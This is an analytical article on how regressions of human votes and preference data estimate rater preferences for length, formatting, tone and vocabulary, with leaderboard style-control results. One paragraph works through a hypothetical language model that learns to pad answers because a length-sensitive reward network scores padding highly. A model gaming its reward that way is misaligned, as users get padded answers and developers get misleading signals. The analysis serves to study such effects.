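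Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, a careful rater would value responses A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. In every pair, most raters choose the better response, but A's advantages are hard to see, so the log-odds could be 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C, and 0.5 for B over C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. No set of scores fits exactly, because A's lead over C should equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Xing found such inconsistencies in 15,001 Arena votes. They accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds between language models, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone. The excess is small, and pooling different prompts and raters could also have caused it.

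### What an omitted variable does to a weight

Now suppose that choices depend on length $L$ and substance $S$, meaning the amount of correct and useful content, and that the true weights are 0.1 and 0.5:

$$\text{log-odds} = 0.1L + 0.5S.$$

The analyst can count words but has no measure of substance. In these data, each extra unit of length comes with 0.4 extra units of substance on average, so $S = 0.4L + u$, where $u$ is the part of substance that is unrelated to length. Substituting gives

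$$\text{log-odds} = 0.1L + 0.5(0.4L + u) = 0.3L + 0.5u.$$

A regression on length alone therefore gives a weight of about 0.3, three times the true one. This is omitted-variable bias, and collecting more votes narrows the margin of error without removing the bias. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives two conditions for it: the omitted variable must help predict the outcome and must correlate with a variable in the regression. The bias can also reverse a sign. If longer responses were mostly padded, so that substance fell by 0.4 per unit of length, the fitted weight would be 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and raters would appear to dislike length even though they like it.

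Sentence length in the French votes is a likely real case, since its weight nearly vanished once each language model had its own score.

The figure of 0.3 comes from a linear approximation that ignores the leftover term $0.5u$. In a logistic regression, leaving out a predictor shrinks the other weights even if it is unrelated to the other predictors. Suppose one response in each pair is a unit longer, and the true length weight is 1. One response is also more accurate, greater accuracy has a weight of 2, and the more accurate response is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. When the longer response is more accurate, its log-odds of winning are 1 + 2 = 3, and it wins 95% of the time. When it is less accurate, its log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1, and it wins 27% of the time. Overall, longer responses win 61% of votes, so a regression on length alone gives a weight of 0.45 instead of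 1.

If a model omits accuracy, choices that depended on accuracy look like noise, and more noise means smaller weights. *Making apples from oranges* explains that the same shrinkage occurs in a perfectly randomised medical trial of any size. It never changes a weight's sign, according to *Rothman diagrams* (2023). In the example of length and substance, the effect is slight. If both are standardised, a weight of 0.30 becomes roughly 0.29. But adding a good measure of accuracy can therefore raise the weight on length even when accuracy and length are unrelated, so a change in a weight does not prove that the new variable had been biasing it.

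### When controlling for length removes quality

If an analyst could measure substance and added it to the regression, the weight on length would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. Whether 0.1 is the better answer depends on why longer responses have more substance.

Perhaps some language models are better and also happen to write more. Model quality is then a confounder, meaning it affects both response length and the rater's choice. Telling a model to write more would add words without adding substance, and raters would reward each extra unit of length with only 0.1.

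Alternatively, the extra words may add substance. An egg answer might be longer because it explains how to tell when the yolk is firm. Each unit of this added length raises the reward by 0.1 directly and by another 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through the substance it adds. The full effect is 0.3, and controlling for substance removes two-thirds of it. *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments* (2021) derives this over-control bias for the general case.

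Both stories produce the same data and the same two regressions. According to the primer for physics education researchers, variables that carry an effect meet the same statistical conditions as confounders, but an analyst who wants the total effect should control only for confounders. Choosing between the two stories requires knowing how the responses came about.

A similar problem arises when leaderboards control for length. Suppose a leaderboard fits a score for each language model and a weight for length, but has no measure of substance. The length weight again comes out at about 0.3. A language model whose answers are one unit longer and contain 0.4 more units of substance loses 0.3 from its score, even though raters gave only 0.1 of that for length and the other 0.2 for substance. LMSYS acknowledged this risk when it introduced its adjusted ranking, noting that step-by-step reasoning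 can make an answer both longer and better.

Developers who try to remove length from neural reward models run the same risk. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some recent models penalise verbosity, and cites earlier work in which such overcorrection hurt performance. It proposes the narrower goal that length should not change the reward when correctness is the same. Longer answers could still get higher rewards on average if they were correct more often.

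### Three readings of a length weight

Suppose longer responses win more votes even after accounting for which language model wrote them. Raters may like length itself, even when the extra words add nothing. Length may instead be a proxy for content, with raters reading both answers and rewarding the one that contains more of what they need. Or raters who cannot easily judge the content may take length as a cue that an answer is better informed.

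The cue reading follows the lens model from the psychology of judgement, in which people use visible signs to infer a quality they cannot observe directly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* used this model and found that participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. That result fits the cue reading, but also the proxy reading, since the longer responses may really have been more informative. Comparing responses within one conversation, as that study did, rules out differences between prompts and between people, but not differences in content.

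The readings make different predictions about evidence that ordinary votes do not provide:

| Test | Taste for length | Proxy for content | Cue to quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add words but no content | Wins more often | No gain | Wins more often |
| Do the same, but help raters check the content | Still wins more often | No gain | Gain shrinks |
| Ask raters how informative the padded answer is | No change | No change | Rated more informative |
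| Add an accurate measure of content to the regression | Length weight remains | Length weight disappears | Length weight remains |

In practice, no single row separates all three readings. People who like an answer for any reason tend to rate its other qualities more highly, so someone who likes length might also call a padded answer informative. The first two tests are more convincing together, and researchers can run both by editing responses. All three readings can also be partly true, in proportions that vary by rater.

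### Features that rarely differ separately

The effects of correlated features are also hard to separate. Long answers tend to have more lists, so most pairs that differ in one also differ in the other. Only the exceptions, such as a long answer in plain prose paired with a short answer in list form, show whether raters reward length or lists. In the LMSYS analysis, the weight on lists was 0.111 when the regression included only formatting, and 0.031 when it also included length. Adding formatting to a regression on length lowered the length weight only slightly, from 0.267 to 0.249. Length could explain most of the apparent effect of lists equally well.

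When two features are strongly correlated, the data determine their combined weight much better than the split between them. If length and list use, measured in standard deviations, nearly always rise together by the same amount, then weights of 0.3 and 0, 0 and 0.3, or 0.15 and 0.15 give almost the same predictions. A correlation of 0.9 makes the standard error of each weight about 2.3 times as large as it would be with unrelated features. More votes reduce this uncertainty unless the correlation is perfect, but they don't reduce omitted-variable bias.

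Even precisely estimated weights are not comparable effects, because each is estimated with a different set of features held fixed. Holding length fixed makes sense when estimating the effect of lists if length is a confounder. But if writing more leads to lists, holding lists fixed removes part of the effect of length. Epidemiologists call reading every weight as an effect the "table 2 fallacy", after the table where such results usually appear. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) recommends that researchers leave the coefficients on control variables out of their main tables. Interpreting several weights as effects requires justifying a set of controls for each.

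### Measurable and expressed preferences

In the extreme case, a feature has the same value for both responses in every pair. Its difference is then zero in every row, so any weight fits the votes equally well. In the egg example, both responses recommend ten minutes, so no number of votes between them can show whether raters care about the right cooking time.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) separates measurable preferences, the features on which paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, the subset of those features that predict which response the rater chose. In the paper's example, researchers cannot tell from a dataset whether raters favour secular or traditional values if the two responses in every pair express the same one. Researchers can find the measurable features before collecting any votes, and generate more varied responses if an important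 feature is missing.

A weight at or near zero can mean that a feature didn't affect raters' choices, or that it never differed between the responses they compared. In the second case, the data can't show whether the feature matters, but a fit that penalizes large weights still sets its weight to exactly zero. Readers could tell the two cases apart if the table of weights also showed how often each feature differed, or a margin of error from a fit without the penalty.

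The responses shown to raters also affect the other weights. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley-Terry scores match raters' choices exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs the raters saw. Bradley-Terry scores probably never match real choices exactly, so a weight describes how raters reacted to a particular set of responses.

### Averaging over raters who disagree

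A single weight also combines the preferences of all the raters. If 60% of raters have a length weight of 0.5 and 40% have a weight of −0.25, the pooled weight is about 0.2, which matches neither group. In one dataset Movva and colleagues analysed, an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, even though the average annotator strongly preferred lists.

Pooling raters can also produce a ranking that the majority disagrees with. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to raters with unobserved differences ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that rewards a high average rank. Suppose 55% of raters prefer long answers to medium ones and medium to short, while the other 45% prefer medium to short and short to long. Most raters prefer the long answer to the medium one, but if all three pairs are equally common, the medium answer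 wins 72.5% of its comparisons and the long answer 55%, so the medium answer gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. That may be desirable in an assistant for everyone, but the resulting ranking is a poor summary of what most raters want.

A fitted weight is also harder to interpret when raters write their own prompts, because they partly determine which responses they see. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. Most of the evidence about jargon then comes from people with an unusual tolerance for it, so the fitted weight may be wrong for everyone else.

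### Three uses of the same weights

Researchers use fitted weights to predict choices, describe raters, and work out what a neural reward model has learned. Prediction requires the fewest assumptions. New prompts, responses and raters must resemble those in the training data, but the weights don't have to reflect causes. In the example of length and substance, 0.3 is the right weight for predicting votes from length alone, provided longer answers still have more substance.

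Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when such a correlation breaks. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities, and defined the correct choice by a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained neural reward models on the choices without revealing the scores. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was 69.3% on similar data and 64.5% on data where they were negatively correlated. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy fell to 67.6% and 57.8%. Testing only on similar data would have missed most of this drop. The two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset, so this is a realistic concern.

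The statement "raters chose the longer response in 60% of these pairs" needs no assumption, but "raters like length" is a claim about what they would choose if only the length changed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list conditions that are sufficient for such a claim. One is that nothing unmeasured influences both which texts a rater sees and which one the rater prefers. Another is that every combination of features has some chance of occurring, which is doubtful for answers that are both complete and concise. A third is that the features capture everything about the text that affects the choice, which word counts and formatting clearly do not.

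*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the qualities raters intend to reward can be identified from data, even when the misleading qualities are not measured. But the proof assumes that both kinds of quality generate the text through a particular process. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data do not justify assumptions strong enough to isolate a feature's direct effect. This objection is hard to answer for a linear model of surface features without experiments.

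Finding out what a neural reward model has learned requires a regression that predicts the network's scores instead of human votes. Weights fitted to votes describe the training data, and the network's scores can depend on a feature more or less strongly than the votes do. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with length, although its training data contained no explicit preference for length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) that, on edited responses, features such as length and jargon had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

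The weights from this regression depend on the responses in the sample as well as on the network, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, so they can change once training makes a language model write differently. The analyst should also compare scores within each prompt. Otherwise the weights can change when the network adds the same amount to every score for a prompt, even though this doesn't affect which response scores higher. Omitted-variable bias also remains. A network that rewards only substance will appear to reward length if the regression leaves out substance. Editing a response and scoring it again is a more direct test, and unlike a human study it costs almost nothing.

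Weights fitted to votes matter to developers even when the causes of those votes are uncertain, because a reward model trains on the same associations. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure their features cause people's choices, but add that a feature need not be causal for a model to learn it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes two ways a model can learn such a feature: preferred responses may contain more of it on average, or it may correlate with the qualities that raters do reward.

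The reply treats a fitted weight as a warning about what a network could learn, since the network may have better information than the regression. A network that recognises substance can learn weights of 0.1 for length and 0.5 for substance, while one that detects only length will learn a length weight of about 0.3. Suppose the second network is used to train a language model, which learns to add three units of padding to every answer because this raises its reward. The network predicts that raters will prefer the padded version to the original 71% of the time. If raters give padding only 0.1 per unit, they choose it 57% of the time. If they have no preference for length, they choose it half the time, though the network still predicts a clear improvement.

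## Votes on public chatbot leaderboards

In August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was far better. LMSYS suspected that presentation partly explained the tie and published a second ranking that used regression to adjust for length and formatting, a method it called style control. Other leaderboards have since fitted similar regressions to their own votes, usually with more features.

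### Arena's style control

Arena ranks models with a regression that gives each model one score. LMSYS added four features to it: length in tokens and the numbers of list items, headings and bold passages. It measured each feature as a standardised relative difference between the two responses being compared, and fitted the regression three times.

| Feature | Weight, formatting only | Weight, length only | Weight, all four | Win rate for one standard deviation more (all four) |
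| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | – | 0.267 | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| List items | 0.111 | – | 0.031 | 50.8% |
| Headings | 0.044 | – | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| Bold passages | 0.056 | – | 0.019 | 50.5% |

When two models have equal scores, the response that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. A response that is one standard deviation higher in all three kinds of formatting wins only 52% of the time.

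A model that always writes long answers has this small advantage of six percentage points in every vote. On the Elo-style scale that leaderboards commonly use, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so 0.249 in log-odds equals 43 points. Style control lowers a model's score by roughly that much if its answers are on average one standard deviation longer than its opponents'. Several well-known models changed rank as a result. The ranks below include ties.

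| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when the regression controlled for formatting alone and only two when it controlled for length alone, although length has the larger weight. A model's change in rank depends on its style as well as on the weights, and Opus probably used much less formatting than its rivals. The changes were similar on a subset of harder prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

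Arena still uses style control. Its dataset of past rankings includes versions with and without the adjustment for four of Arena's ten leaderboards: text, vision, search and documents. LMArena (2025) found that the style weights were fairly stable across votes from April to July 2025.

The same four features do not suit every kind of response. In August 2025, Arena went back to the unadjusted ranking as the default on its search leaderboard, which ranks models that look things up on the web, after noticing that style affected votes differently there (*Leaderboard Changelog*). Citations may be one reason, since length and formatting are poor substitutes for a citation count. Miroyan et al. (2026), in *Search Arena*, found that the number of citations influenced votes even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims.

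Arena has also added terms to its regression that have nothing to do with style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena found that these votes were biased towards the response on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation, so it added a term for each bias.

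### Tone and emoji

By 2025 many chatbots had become noticeably more cheerful. In April of that year, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended Arena's regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* to test whether this helped the chatbots win votes. They counted emoji and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, assign one of five tones to each chatbot's side of a conversation. They told it to ignore the user's messages and the subject, so a friendly explanation of a disease should still count as positive.

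| Tone | Weight | Weight without length and formatting | Raw win rate against neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 | – |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 | 54% |

Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. The weights for formatting were 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists, 0.014 for bold and −0.004 for emoji.

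Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, yet the very positive tone's weight of 0.0285 would by itself raise a win rate from 50% to less than 51%. Part of the discrepancy arises because every reply has exactly one tone, so the weights, like those for part-of-speech shares, are meaningful only in comparison with one another. The gap between very positive and neutral is 0.0285 + 0.0258, or about 0.054.

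That gap may understate the effect of a change in tone. If Chen and colleagues standardised the tone labels as the original style control did, switching a reply from neutral to very positive changes both labels by more than one standard deviation. If each label differs between the two replies in a quarter of all pairs, its standard deviation is 0.5, so the gap doubles to 0.11 and the very positive reply wins 53% of the time. For it to win 64% of the time, the labels would have to differ in only about 1% of pairs, which is implausible for such common tones.

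Most of the 64% must therefore come from other differences between the replies. Length and formatting explain only a little, since leaving them out widens the gap from 0.054 to 0.088. The main factor is probably which models wrote the replies. Chen and colleagues observe that recent models seem more expressive than older ones. If recent models also give better answers, cheerful replies will win often even when voters don't care about cheerfulness. The raw win rate includes this advantage, while the regression assigns it to the models' own scores.

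More strangely, very negative replies beat merely negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time, though they lost to positive and very positive ones. Chen and colleagues think that many of these votes came from people who had asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and who preferred a chatbot that insulted them to one that was mildly disapproving or changed the subject. If so, the replies labeled very negative are mostly ones that followed an unusual instruction. The win rates are not good evidence that voters like rudeness, or even that they prefer any strong emotion to none. Comparing win rates for prompts that do and do not request insults would test this explanation.

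Adjusting for tone and emoji as well as style moved Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental down the leaderboard and Claude 3.7 up. Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental is an unusually exuberant version of Meta's Llama 4.

### Length and waiting time on SEAL Showdown

People usually visit Arena to compare models. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, instead collects votes from people already using its chat application. The application occasionally offers to show them two responses to their latest message, one from the model they have been using and one from a rival. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the resulting leaderboard, which had 13 entries in September 2025. The leaderboard's regression counts ties as half-wins and includes a term for the model already in use, much like the term Arena later added for models from the same company.

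Much longer responses usually won in the raw votes. A response that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the remaining 13% were ties, the longer response won 77% of the votes that picked a winner. But 2,000 tokens is well over a thousand words, and responses that differ this much in length are likely to differ in other ways too. The shorter one may be a refusal, or a quick summary where the user wanted a full document. These win rates are also not adjusted for which models tend to write at length.

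The adjusted regression includes differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. All three had positive weights, but Scale AI doesn't report their sizes, so readers can only judge them by their effect on the ranking. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first place to fourth. Controlling for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI had shown o3's output unmodified, often without Markdown, so users saw plain text next to formatted answers from other models.

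The positive weight on loading time means that, other things equal, people preferred the response that took longer to arrive. Scale AI doubts that anyone enjoys waiting. It suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful work, or that the responses could differ in some way that wasn't measured. One possibility is that the slower model reasoned before answering, which takes time and can improve the answer. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes only the delay.

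If extra reasoning is part of the explanation, controlling for loading time removes some of its benefit, which is the over-control problem described earlier. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh when the regression controlled only for loading time, while the same model without extended thinking fell from second to fourth. But Scale AI also found that the thinking versions of Claude models did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, so at least some of the loading time probably went toward better answers.

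### Thirteen features in French votes

*What Wins a Vote?* includes the widest range of text features. It scores 116 models using 137,293 decisive votes on French-language conversations from Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. The site chose both models at random for 72% of these votes. The median response was 691 tokens long, counting everything the model had written before the vote.

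The researchers began with five kinds of formatting. The table shows how much a response's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of each. The statistical models behind these estimates also include a score for each language model. An asterisk marks an estimate that the researchers could not distinguish from zero after correcting for the number of tests.

| Feature | By itself | With other formatting | With all 13 features |
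| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7%* |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8%* | +2.4% |

The association between lists and winning votes almost disappears when the regression includes all 13 features, although a regression with lists alone would suggest that voters clearly like them. Bold keeps the largest weight of the five, but 11% higher odds raise a 50% chance of winning only to 52.6%. The last column uses slightly fewer votes because the language measures were missing for some responses. This hardly affects the comparison, since bold's weight on that smaller set was +20.4% with only formatting in the regression.

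The other eight features in the full regression measure length and language.

| Feature | Change in odds, all 13 features | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length in tokens | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Type-token ratio, moving average | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Type-token ratio, whole text | −26.3% | 42.4% |
| Reading ease (French formula) | −0.8%* | 49.8% |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | −3.7%* | 49.1% |
| Coleman-Liau grade level | +3.4% | 50.8% |
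| Average sentence length | +2.3%* | 50.6% |
| Share of long sentences | −3.6% | 49.1% |

The length weight of +8.3% reflects only part of the preference for long responses. The whole-text type-token ratio falls as a response gets longer, so its large negative weight also favours long responses. When the researchers added length to the formatting features alone, it had the largest weight, and it shrank only when they added the language measures. The French results therefore don't show that length matters less than bold.

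Length also seems to matter more for short answers. When the researchers split the votes by length, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers but only 6.3% among the longer ones. An extra paragraph may complete a brief answer but add little to an essay. A linear weight on raw token counts averages these effects together.

Vocabulary variety, as measured by the moving average, is the steadiest of the language features. Length cannot explain its weight, since variety is almost unrelated to length, and the result held under other measures. The odds rose by 12.7% with MTLD, by 11.7% without common function words such as "le" and "de", and by 13.3% without capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names. But varied vocabulary may be a proxy for covering more specific points, which takes more different words than padding or repetition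 does. Consistent with this, the weight was much larger among long answers (+16.5%) than among short ones (+4.5%). *What Wins a Vote?* avoids the term "richness" because variety may be a proxy.

Readability contributed little. The three readability formulas overlap so much that the researchers do not interpret the small positive weight on Coleman-Liau, and two of them were designed for English. The French data therefore give little evidence that voters generally prefer simple or difficult prose, although preferences that differ by topic could cancel out in the average.

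As with sentence length, leaving out the scores for individual models makes these weights much larger. The weight for bold text rises from +11.0% to +29.1%, and the weight for the moving-average type-token ratio rises from +16.8% to +32.3%.

All the style features together add little to the regression's accuracy. Using model scores and formatting, it picked the winner in 63.5% of votes. Adding length raised this to 63.7%, and adding the language features raised it to 64.2%. These figures come from the same votes used to fit the regression, so accuracy on new votes would probably be a little lower. More than a third of the votes went against the regression's prediction, whether because of content, personal taste or chance.

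### Different topics and tasks

The French researchers found a positive weight on bold in all 14 subject areas they examined separately. It ranged from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government, though the estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise. These regressions included only formatting, so the figures are best compared with the overall estimate of +22.3% from the same method.

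The kind of task made more difference than the subject. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% when the user had asked for code and lowered them by 6.1% when the user had asked for a piece of writing. These opposite effects probably average out in the formatting regression, where code blocks had a weight near zero, so a single weight can be misleading. Bold had a negative estimate only for translations, where emphasis probably adds little, but the margin of error there includes zero. The exact figures for each task are provisional because the researchers sorted prompts by keywords without checking the categories by hand, and about a third of prompts fell into "other".

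### Small weights, large changes in rank

Controlling for formatting barely changed the French ranking as a whole, with a correlation of 0.985 between the scores before and after. However, Mistral Large 2512, from the French company Mistral, fell from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Controlling for all 13 features gave a correlation of 0.931 and moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

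Such jumps are possible because many models have nearly equal scores. If a model consistently uses more bold, headings and lists than its opponents, the adjustment lowers its score a little for each, and together these reductions can drop it below dozens of close competitors. The jumps were even larger on Compar:IA's live site, which adjusts for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without the adjustment and 1st with it, while Mistral Medium 2508 ranked 2nd without it and 28th with it.

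*What Wins a Vote?* found that the adjusted ranking agreed less than the raw one with benchmarks that do not depend on votes, although many people would find the adjusted order more believable because they expect GPT-5.3 to be the stronger model. If voters' preference for formatting were a pure bias, removing it should have brought the ranking closer to measured ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation across 38 models was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 with formatting controlled and 0.64 with all 13 features controlled. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks that had enough models to compare.

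None of the seven differences between the raw and formatting-controlled rankings was statistically clear, and the index's comparison did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. The benchmarks also test skills such as science and programming, while visitors to Compar:IA often want advice or an explanation. The evidence is too weak to show that style control makes rankings worse, but it does not support the view that an adjusted ranking is a purer measure of ability. As with length, the adjustment may remove some quality along with any bias. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

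### Votes after longer conversations

Visitors to Compar:IA can vote after one exchange or continue the conversation first. About 89% of the votes came after a single user message. The researchers let the weights differ between these votes and the rest.

| Feature, with all 13 in the regression | After one message | After several |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headings | +8.6% | +3.5% |
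| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Type-token ratio, moving average | +16.2% | +13.7% |

The drops for bold and headings were statistically significant, but those for length and vocabulary were not. In the regression with only formatting features, the weight on bold fell from +30.1% to +7.4%, but the weight on lists hardly changed. Letting the formatting weights vary by topic made almost no difference to this pattern.

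Noise alone can't explain why the weights differ after long conversations. Votes might be more erratic then because there is more to weigh up, but extra noise shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, as explained earlier. Here the log-odds weight on bold fell by almost 80% and the one on vocabulary by about 15%.

*What Wins a Vote?* proposes that bold text and headings show voters at a glance where the important points are, and that this helps most when voters have little else to go on. After several exchanges, voters have also seen whether each model remembers what was said and accepts corrections. The paper connects this to educational psychology, where a review of 103 studies found that such visual cues help people learn. But the review did not find that the cues helped beginners more than knowledgeable learners, so it does not directly support the idea that formatting matters less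 as voters learn more about the models.

People also choose whether to continue a conversation. Those who do may have harder questions or more patience, and might have paid less attention to bold text even after one message. The way the study counts formatting could also contribute. It adds up bold passages over the whole conversation, so a difference of ten may be obvious in one answer but barely noticeable across five. However, length also adds up over the conversation, and its weight fell much less. The signpost theory remains plausible, and an arena could test it by randomly adding or removing bold text in short and long conversations.

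### Reports written by AI agents

Some of the same patterns appear in votes on language-model agents that run code and produce whole documents. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people who had uploaded their own data and received two competing analyses, typically with a report of about 13 pages. In a regression with nine features, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of figures raised the odds of winning by 68%. The same increase raised the odds by 59% for running time, 58% for the number of tables and 24% for the number of files. Word count had a positive weight by itself (+28%) but no clear weight in the joint regression, so these voters appear to have rewarded visible content more than length. In 37 pairs where three language-model judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct, people chose the more correct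 one only 40.5% of the time. The judges chose it in 68% to 78% of cases, but that result is partly circular because they had also decided which report was more correct.

### Where the platforms agree and differ

Longer responses and more heavily formatted ones both tend to win on Arena, SEAL Showdown and Compar:IA, even after the regressions account for which model wrote them. The agreement is informative because the settings differ. Arena's voters are visitors with no instructions, SEAL Showdown's are people in the middle of ordinary conversations on Scale AI's application, and Compar:IA's are French speakers on a government website. In the two studies that also measured time, slower responses had the advantage.

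The platforms differ more in which kind of formatting matters. With only formatting in the regression, lists had the largest weight on Arena (0.111), followed by bold (0.056). In the French votes, bold had the largest weight (0.174 in log-odds) and lists ranked third of five (0.064). Emoji had a small positive weight in France and almost none on Arena.

French voters may have different tastes, or the models that wrote the French answers, many of them newer, may use bold more effectively. The two studies also measured formatting differently. LMSYS used relative differences, so Arena's weight on bold largely reflects whether a response used any, while the French study used raw counts, which also reflect how much. Someone would have to run the same formulas on both sets of votes to find out which explanation is right.

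The length weights are also hard to compare. The French weight is 0.08 in log-odds, about a third of Arena's 0.249, but in the French regression the coefficient on whole-text type-token ratio captures some of the effect of length.

### What volunteers' votes cannot show

Arena reported more than 82 million votes by June 2026, while Constantin put the figure at more than 10 million for the same month. Even 82 million votes cannot measure the preferences of people who never visit such sites. Compar:IA has no information about its voters' backgrounds. Scale AI's users are far from typical, as 89% have at least some college education and their median age is 31. However, 95% of its votes came from users who made fewer than 20 comparisons each, so a few enthusiasts did not determine the result.

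A vote also records an immediate reaction. It does not show whether the voter read both answers to the end, checked a fact, or later found that the advice worked. Arena's agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, also measures what people do, such as downloading the files an agent produced, expressing disapproval, or asking it to try again. These signals are better measures of usefulness, although someone can still download a well-presented file that contains mistakes.

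The responses are not a neutral sample either. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies test unreleased models there under code names and use the feedback to decide which version to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores, and argues that unequal access to Arena's data lets some developers tailor their models to its voters. If earlier votes favoured lists, later models may use more of them, including in places where they don't help. A falling weight on lists could then mean that voters had changed their minds, or only that lists had become common and less useful.

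Votes alone also cannot isolate the effect of formatting or length. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of both. In September 2026 *What Wins a Vote?* was still calling on arenas to randomly vary the formatting of identical content.

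## Choices in annotated preference datasets

Reward models usually learn from datasets built for training, whose raters often had a more definite task than Arena's visitors. The most studied of these datasets is HH-RLHF, which contains about 169,000 pairs of replies. Crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's language models and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and less harmful of two replies.

### Length, readability and vocabulary

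*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* compares the chosen and rejected responses in four datasets to find simple rules that predict which response was chosen. A program could then use these rules to label new pairs without paid raters. People made the choices in two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and MT-Bench. MT-Bench contains about 3,300 judgments of answers from six language models, mostly made by graduate students. The other two datasets are versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored the responses. One version uses GPT-4's overall score to determine the chosen response, and the other uses the average of its ratings for separate qualities.

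The table gives t-statistics, each of which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard error of that difference. A positive value means chosen responses had more of the feature, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

| Feature | HH-RLHF | MT-Bench | UltraFeedback (overall score) | UltraFeedback (average rating) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
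| Length | 4.12 | 5.92 | 9.38 | 18.12 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | −4.15 | −1.96 | −1.60 | −4.11 |
| Type-token ratio | −5.60 | −7.28 | −1.95 | −9.89 |
| Count of numbers | 1.49 | 3.11 | 5.53 | 10.33 |

In all four datasets, the chosen responses were longer on average, harder to read and less varied in vocabulary, though the readability difference in one version of UltraFeedback could be due to chance. The researchers also report more positive sentiment in chosen responses, but the published sentiment statistics are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for numbers and don't fit the p-values beside them.

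The vocabulary result probably repeats the length result. The study used the plain type-token ratio, which tends to fall as responses get longer, so its negative weight in *What Wins a Vote?* also favoured long responses. Longer responses also tend to contain more numbers. The researchers tested each feature separately, without holding length fixed, so the table may contain one strong finding, about length, and several results that follow from it.

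A large t-statistic can also come from a tiny difference in a large sample. The t-statistics for length in HH-RLHF and MT-Bench look similar, but the first comes from well over 10,000 pairs and the second from about 900. The accuracy of the rules shows how much the two datasets differ.

| Rule for picking the winner | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer | 52.4% | 70.0% |
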